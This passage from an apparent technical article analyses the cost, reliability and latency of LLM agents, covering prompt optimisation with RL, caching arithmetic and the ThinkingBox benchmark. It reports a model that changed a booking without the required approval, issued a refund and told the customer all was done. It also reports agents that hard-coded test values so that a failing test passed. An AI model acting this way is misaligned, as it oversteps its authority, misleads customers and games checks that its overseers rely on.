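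On SWE-bench Verified, the task most like a long agent run, the single agent's score fell from 33.3% to 30.0%. Judging by the scores, the test seems to have had only 30 issues, so the agent would have solved one fewer. Several of the other tests also look small, so the extreme results are less reliable than the averages.

### Optimising the prompt and the weights

Ziems and colleagues tried combining the two methods. They first used MIPROv2, an older optimiser that searches for instructions and exemplars, then froze the prompt and trained with GRPO. The table averages three tasks and two models with 8 billion parameters:

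| Method | Average score | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 66.3 | 0 |
| Prompt only | 70.0 | 1.4 |
| GRPO only | 71.2 | 37.4 |
| Prompt, then GRPO | 73.4 | About 39 |

Rewriting the prompt achieved three quarters of GRPO's gain with about 4% of the computing time. Combining the two scored 2.2 points higher than GRPO alone. Ziems and colleagues think a better prompt gives RL more successful runs to learn from at the start.

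That head start seems to fade with longer training. When Tiwari and colleagues ran GEPA once and then trained with RL, the results were almost the same as with RL alone (41.5% against 41.4% on CodeIO, and 19.3% against 19.7% on HoVer-hard). Giving GEPA a much larger budget before RL did not help. *Grounded in Reality* (2025), which trained a proactive assistant on recorded logs, had a similar result. Prompt optimisation raised the average reward from 2.69 to 3.07 before RL, but after RL the 7B model scored 3.21 with the optimised prompt and 3.27 with the original.

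Alternating the two methods worked better. After every six RL steps, Tiwari and colleagues had GEPA rewrite the prompts for the current model and keep up to eight of them. The attempts at each problem used different prompts, so RL's comparison between attempts also showed which prompts worked. This reached 43.7% on CodeIO and 22.9% on HoVer-hard, about two and three points above RL alone, respectively. GEPA added 18% to 48% more runs per step, but the model needed 16% to 51% fewer runs in total to match RL's best score because it took far fewer steps.

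Prompts that score best before training are not necessarily the best ones to train with. In *P²O* (2026), a stronger model's maths prompts for Qwen3-4B reached a top score of 31.7% on the tuning questions, compared with 26.7% for prompts the small model wrote for itself. After training, the small model's own prompts gave better results, possibly because a prompt helps only if it brings out behaviour that the model can absorb. *WHALE* (2026) extends the alternating approach to the whole harness by training on successful runs and then searching for a harness that suits the new weights.

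A model trained by alternating prompt rewriting with RL still needs its evolved prompt. On HoVer-hard, Tiwari and colleagues' model scored 21.2% with the prompt that evolved alongside it, but only 11.6% with the original prompt. A model trained by RL alone scored 16.4% in the same test. The builder therefore must keep the longer prompt, pay for it at every step and update it along with the weights.

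## What a successful run costs

The prompts that GEPA writes add to the price of every model call, but on a long run the agent usually spends more rereading its own transcript. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this on SWE-bench Verified in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* They ran the OpenHands coding agent on all 500 issues with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, four times per issue, and recorded the tokens and dollar cost of each model call.

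### Where the tokens go

On average, an issue took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code and about 3,500 times as many as a single-reply coding puzzle. The tasks involve very different amounts of work, so the ratios don't show that the agents were wasteful. Input tokens account for most of the gap. The input grows quadratically, although Bai and colleagues call the growth exponential.

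In an analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, text read from the cache was the largest item in every phase of the work, in both tokens and dollars, though the analysis doesn't include a single figure for reading's share of the cost. *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026) cites usage data from the company Vantage that put input at about 85% of the cost of a typical agent session.

New text causes sudden jumps in cost. In one 31-step run, the cost of cached text rose slowly, while opening files, running tests and writing scripts made individual steps expensive. Trimming a long tool result therefore saves money on the first call that includes it and on every later call.

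The issue that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. Token use could differ by a factor of 30 between runs on the same issue, although the highest of four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the lowest. Accuracy rose slightly from the run with the fewest tokens to the next and then levelled off, and the runs that used more tokens contained far more repeated views and edits of the same file.

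The cost of a run is also hard to predict. Of the issues that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average issue expected to take over an hour. The models' estimates of their own token use were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39. According to *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a cheap trial can help predict the cost of a new task, and a more careful task description can substantially reduce token use on some tasks.

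### What caching does to the sums

Suppose that the provider charges full price for a token when the model first reads it and a tenth of that afterwards. If a run reads $S$ input tokens in total, of which $N$ are new, the bill is equivalent to

$$B = N + 0.1\,(S - N)$$

full-price tokens. The table applies this to the earlier example of an ordinary loop, with a 2,000-token prompt, of which 1,600 tokens are exemplars, and 300 new tokens per step.

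| Steps | Exemplars in the prompt | Input tokens read | New tokens | Equivalent at full price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | 13,000 | 3,200 | 4,180 |
| 5 | No | 5,000 | 1,600 | 1,940 |
| 50 | Yes | 467,500 | 16,700 | 61,780 |
| 50 | No | 387,500 | 15,100 | 52,340 |

At 50 steps, caching cuts the input bill by 87%, and dropping the exemplars saves about 15% of what remains. At five steps, dropping them halves the bill even with caching. The saving is smaller for an agent that runs constantly, because the provider may already have the instructions and exemplars cached from an earlier run. If the whole prompt is cached from the start, dropping the exemplars saves about a third of the input bill at five steps.

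Cached text is cheap per token, but there is so much of it that it still makes up 73% of the input cost of a 50-step run. If the model writes 100 of the 300 tokens at each step, and output costs five times as much as input, output adds the equivalent of 25,000 input tokens. Input then accounts for 71% of the total cost.

Caching also weakens the case for planning every call in advance. At 50 steps, the ordinary loop reads 27 times as many tokens as ReWOO, but with caching it costs only about 3.6 times as much. Very long runs depend on caching to be affordable. According to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), the first runs on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of long software tasks, averaged 27.2 million tokens. At GPT-5.4's input price of $1.25 per million, that would cost $34 without caching and about $3 if nearly all the tokens came from the cache.

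Real bills are a little higher than this formula suggests. Anthropic, for example, charges 25% extra to store text in the cache. The entries that Bai and colleagues priced last only five minutes, so an agent that waits ten minutes for a test suite may pay full price for its whole transcript again. *FlowPlan* (2026) points out that caching lowers the price of repeated text but not the number of tokens, so the context window fills up just as fast.

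### Adding the cost of failure

A cheap agent that often fails can be expensive. Let $c$ be the average price of a run, $p$ the chance that it succeeds, and $F$ the cost of a failure, such as the time a person spends redoing the task. The expected cost is

$$c + (1-p)\,F$$

Take one agent that costs $0.50 per run and succeeds 90% of the time, and another that costs $0.05 and succeeds 60% of the time:

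| Cost of a failure | $0.50 agent, 90% success | $0.05 agent, 60% success |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.51 | $0.09 |
| $1.50 | $0.65 | $0.65 |
| $20.00 | $2.50 | $8.05 |

The two agents break even when a failed run costs $F = \$1.50$, which is the difference in their prices divided by the difference in their success rates. A few minutes of an employee's time cost more than that, so the more expensive agent is usually the better choice when a person has to fix the failures.

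Failures cost the least when a program can detect them and nothing needs undoing. The owner can then run the cheap agent first and pass the tasks it fails to the expensive one, a simple form of cascade. This costs an average of $0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.50 = \$0.25$ per task, half the price of always using the expensive agent. If the two agents' failures were independent, the pair would succeed 96% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, since the cheap agent tends to fail on the harder tasks.

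The success rate also affects the price of a run. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier study, SWE-Effi, which found that failed attempts used about four times the resources of successful ones. At that ratio, an average attempt costs 2.2 times as much as a successful one for an agent with a 60% success rate, and 1.3 times as much for an agent with a 90% success rate. Part of the gap exists because hard tasks are longer and more likely to fail. But the models in Bai and colleagues' study differ in how much they waste. GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens on the 100 issues that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved, while Kimi K2 used about 2 million more. A spending limit per run would prevent some of this waste.

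### The price of dependable runs

Microsoft's ThinkingBox tests whether agents can do the same office task correctly every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents its 507 support tasks, written for five invented companies, including a hotel group, a car insurer and a bank. The agent talks to a simulated customer or employee and changes the company's records through tools. A program compares the final database with the correct one, so it also catches changes the agent should not have made.

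They ran 18 models 20 times on each task and estimated the cost from public token prices. The cost per attempt in the table is the total divided by the 10,140 attempts.

| Model | Success rate (%) | Tasks passed in all 20 attempts | Cost per attempt | Cost per success | Total cost per task passed in all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 82 | $0.08 | $0.13 | $9.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 128 | $0.09 | $0.13 | $6.80 |
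| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 | 38 | $0.09 | $0.18 | $24.36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 231 | $0.17 | $0.29 | $7.45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 241 | $0.32 | $0.48 | $13.30 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per success, but GPT-5.4 had the lowest cost per task that passed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded less often than GPT-5.4 overall, but it had nearly twice as many tasks that passed every time. It also had 147 tasks that failed every time, compared with 45 for GPT-5.4. This makes Astra easier to manage, because an owner can test each kind of task in advance, give Astra the ones it always passes and leave the rest to people.

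The last column is for comparing models and doesn't predict what a future task will cost. Its values depend on the number of attempts, and 20 successes in a row are weaker evidence than they look, because an agent that succeeds 86% of the time would still pass all 20 attempts about one time in 20.

The reported cost for Qwen3.8-27B is probably too high because it seems to include little or no discount for caching. The published token counts come to about 378,000 tokens per run, which would cost close to the reported amount if nearly all of them were full-price input. If 90% of the input came from the cache, a run would cost about $0.04 and the cost per success would be about $0.08, the lowest in the table. Even then, GPT-5.4 would have the lower expected cost whenever a failure costs more than about $0.34.

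Owners may not notice these failures. In an analysis of about 80,000 failed runs by 12 models, 81% ended normally after changing at least one record, and 67% also had no error message in the last tool result. A cascade that calls a better model only after an error would miss most of these failures.

### Rewarding the final state

ThinkingBox's check can also serve as the reward in RL. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 if every check on the final records passed and 0 otherwise. Before training, they ran the model several times on each candidate task and kept 187 tasks on which it had both successes and failures, since GRPO needs a mix of results. The run took 50 steps on 24 H100 GPUs, with 8 attempts at each of 18 tasks per step, or about 7,200 attempts in total.

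*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a test case in which a traveller asks to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which requires a manager's approval. The untrained model changed the booking without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, refunded money and told the traveller that everything was done. The trained model left the booking and payments alone in all 20.

The success rate across the benchmark rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. The number of tasks passed every time rose from 38 to 107, while the number passed at least once fell from 453 to 446, according to PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the release. RL therefore seems to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already do, without teaching it to do many new ones.

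If the trained model uses as many tokens as before, its total cost per task passed every time falls from $24.36 to about $8.65, close to GPT-6 Astra's. With the caching correction, the break-even point against GPT-5.4 rises from $0.34 to about $1.00, so the small model is the better choice for more kinds of task, but only where mistakes cost little. The test tasks were new to the model but came from the same kinds of workflow as the training tasks. Microsoft has not published the training tasks, so the result is harder for others to check.

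### Training and hosting

Training adds a fixed cost $T$, which the owner spreads over the $n$ runs made before the model needs retraining. The expected cost per run becomes

$$c + (1-p)\,F + \frac{T}{n}$$

Here $T$ includes the teacher's help in training, the training runs and the work of building the environment. If a graphics card rents for $2.50 an hour, 24 cost $60 an hour. Li and colleagues don't say how long their training run took. If it took one day, it would cost $1,440, and a model that saves $0.046 per run compared with GPT-5.4 would recover that after about 31,000 runs. Recovering the cost of a week of training would take about 220,000 runs, and a change to the company's tools could force retraining before then.

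Training can also raise $c$. T1 took 94 turns per task after RL, compared with 32 for the SFT model. At 1,500 new tokens per turn, with the same caching discount and no compaction, a run's input would cost 6.4 times as much. T1 solved more tasks, but the input cost per solved task would still be about five times as high. That may be worth paying for a difficult software task but not for a routine refund.

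Anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model may also have to host it. One H100 at $2.50 an hour costs about $1,825 a month, whether it is busy or idle. Li and colleagues ran each copy of Qwen3.8-27B on a single card. Paying for the same model by the token would cost $0.04 to $0.09 per run, so a private card becomes cheaper above 20,000 to 46,000 runs a month, or one run every one to two minutes, day and night. An agent that works only office hours would have to fit the same number of runs into about a quarter of the time.

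Whether a card can handle that many runs depends heavily on the software. With the same model on the same machine, Mane got about ten times as much usable throughput from the best of three serving set-ups as from the worst. Anyone who compares hosting with buying tokens should first measure their own throughput.

Hosting a model can still make sense for a large organisation. AI Engineer's *Shipping like a startup, regulated like a bank* (2026) summarises a talk by David Abitbol of the financial company Revolut, which serves the open-weight model GLM 5.3 to its engineers on 56 B200 graphics cards. When Revolut paid for a commercial coding agent by the token, some engineers ran up large bills without a clear benefit, so the company set limits. Engineers then saved their tokens for difficult coding and stopped using AI for the work around it. With its own cards, Revolut pays the same however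 many tokens they use, up to the cards' capacity. Abitbol reports that engineers wrote and delivered features much faster after the move, but other changes may have contributed.

### Adapted prompts and routing on a banking benchmark

In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (O'Reilly Radar, 4 December 2026), Nambiar used a banking benchmark to test whether a cheap model can match an expensive one without training. Different models can make different mistakes with the same prompt, so Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model. One configuration also sent difficult situations to a larger model. Nambiar measured success on held-out tasks and the full inference cost at three budget levels.

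The cost figures leave out developer time. Claude Opus 5 cost $0.32 per attempt on ThinkingBox, so cutting a similar price to 7% would bring it to about $0.02 and save $0.29 per run. If adapting the prompts and building the router took $10,000 of a developer's time, the owner would need about 34,000 runs to recover it, and would have to repeat some of the work after switching models. This is a fixed cost, like $T$ in the formula for training.

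The method also needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones, so that the developer can see which instructions to fix and when the larger model should take over. Cheap models evaluate their own work poorly. Mane gave a local model a task that should have ended with a failing test, and in 10 of 13 configurations the agent made the test pass by hard-coding the expected value.

Mane proposes using a cheap model for any step whose acceptance check can be written before the step runs, and a frontier model for the other steps and for reviewing the result. The reviewer should read only the specification and the finished change. If it reads everything the cheap model read, the owner pays the higher price for the same tokens and loses most of the saving.

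### How long a run takes

A cheap run can still be too slow for someone who is waiting for the answer. The time for one step is roughly

$$t = \frac{n_{\text{new}}}{v_{\text{read}}} + \frac{n_{\text{out}}}{v_{\text{write}}} + t_{\text{tool}}$$

where $n_{\text{new}}$ is the number of input tokens that are not in the cache, $n_{\text{out}}$ the number of tokens the model writes, $v_{\text{read}}$ and $v_{\text{write}}$ the speeds at which it reads and writes, and $t_{\text{tool}}$ the time the tool takes. Models read much faster than they write, because they can process many input tokens at once but generate output one token at a time.

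Suppose that the model in the 50-step example reads 5,000 tokens per second and writes 50, that it writes 100 tokens per step, and that each tool call takes one second:

| Version of the run | Reading (s) | Writing (s) | Tools (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 100 | 50 | 153 |
| Without caching | 94 | 100 | 50 | 244 |
| With a model twice as fast | 2 | 50 | 50 | 102 |
| With half as many steps | 2 | 50 | 25 | 77 |

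A smaller model usually reads and writes faster, but it doesn't speed up the tools. If an agent makes 50 calls that each run a 30-second test suite, the tools take 25 minutes and the faster model saves less than a minute. Taking fewer steps reduces reading, writing and tool time, provided the remaining steps don't get longer. An agent can take fewer steps by making independent calls in parallel or writing one program that makes many calls. Fine-tuning can also speed up an agent, as when FireAct cut GPT-3.5's time per question from 9.0 seconds to 2.7.

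A small model may lose its speed advantage by taking more steps. On ThinkingBox, Qwen3.8-27B made about 14 model calls per run and GPT-5.4 about 8, so Qwen would have to finish each step in a little over half the time to keep up. Models that reason at length before each call also take longer to generate their output. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, estimates time per task on τ³-Banking by dividing the number of output tokens by the model's output speed. The estimate is useful for comparing models, but it seems to leave out the time tools take, which also adds to a customer's wait.
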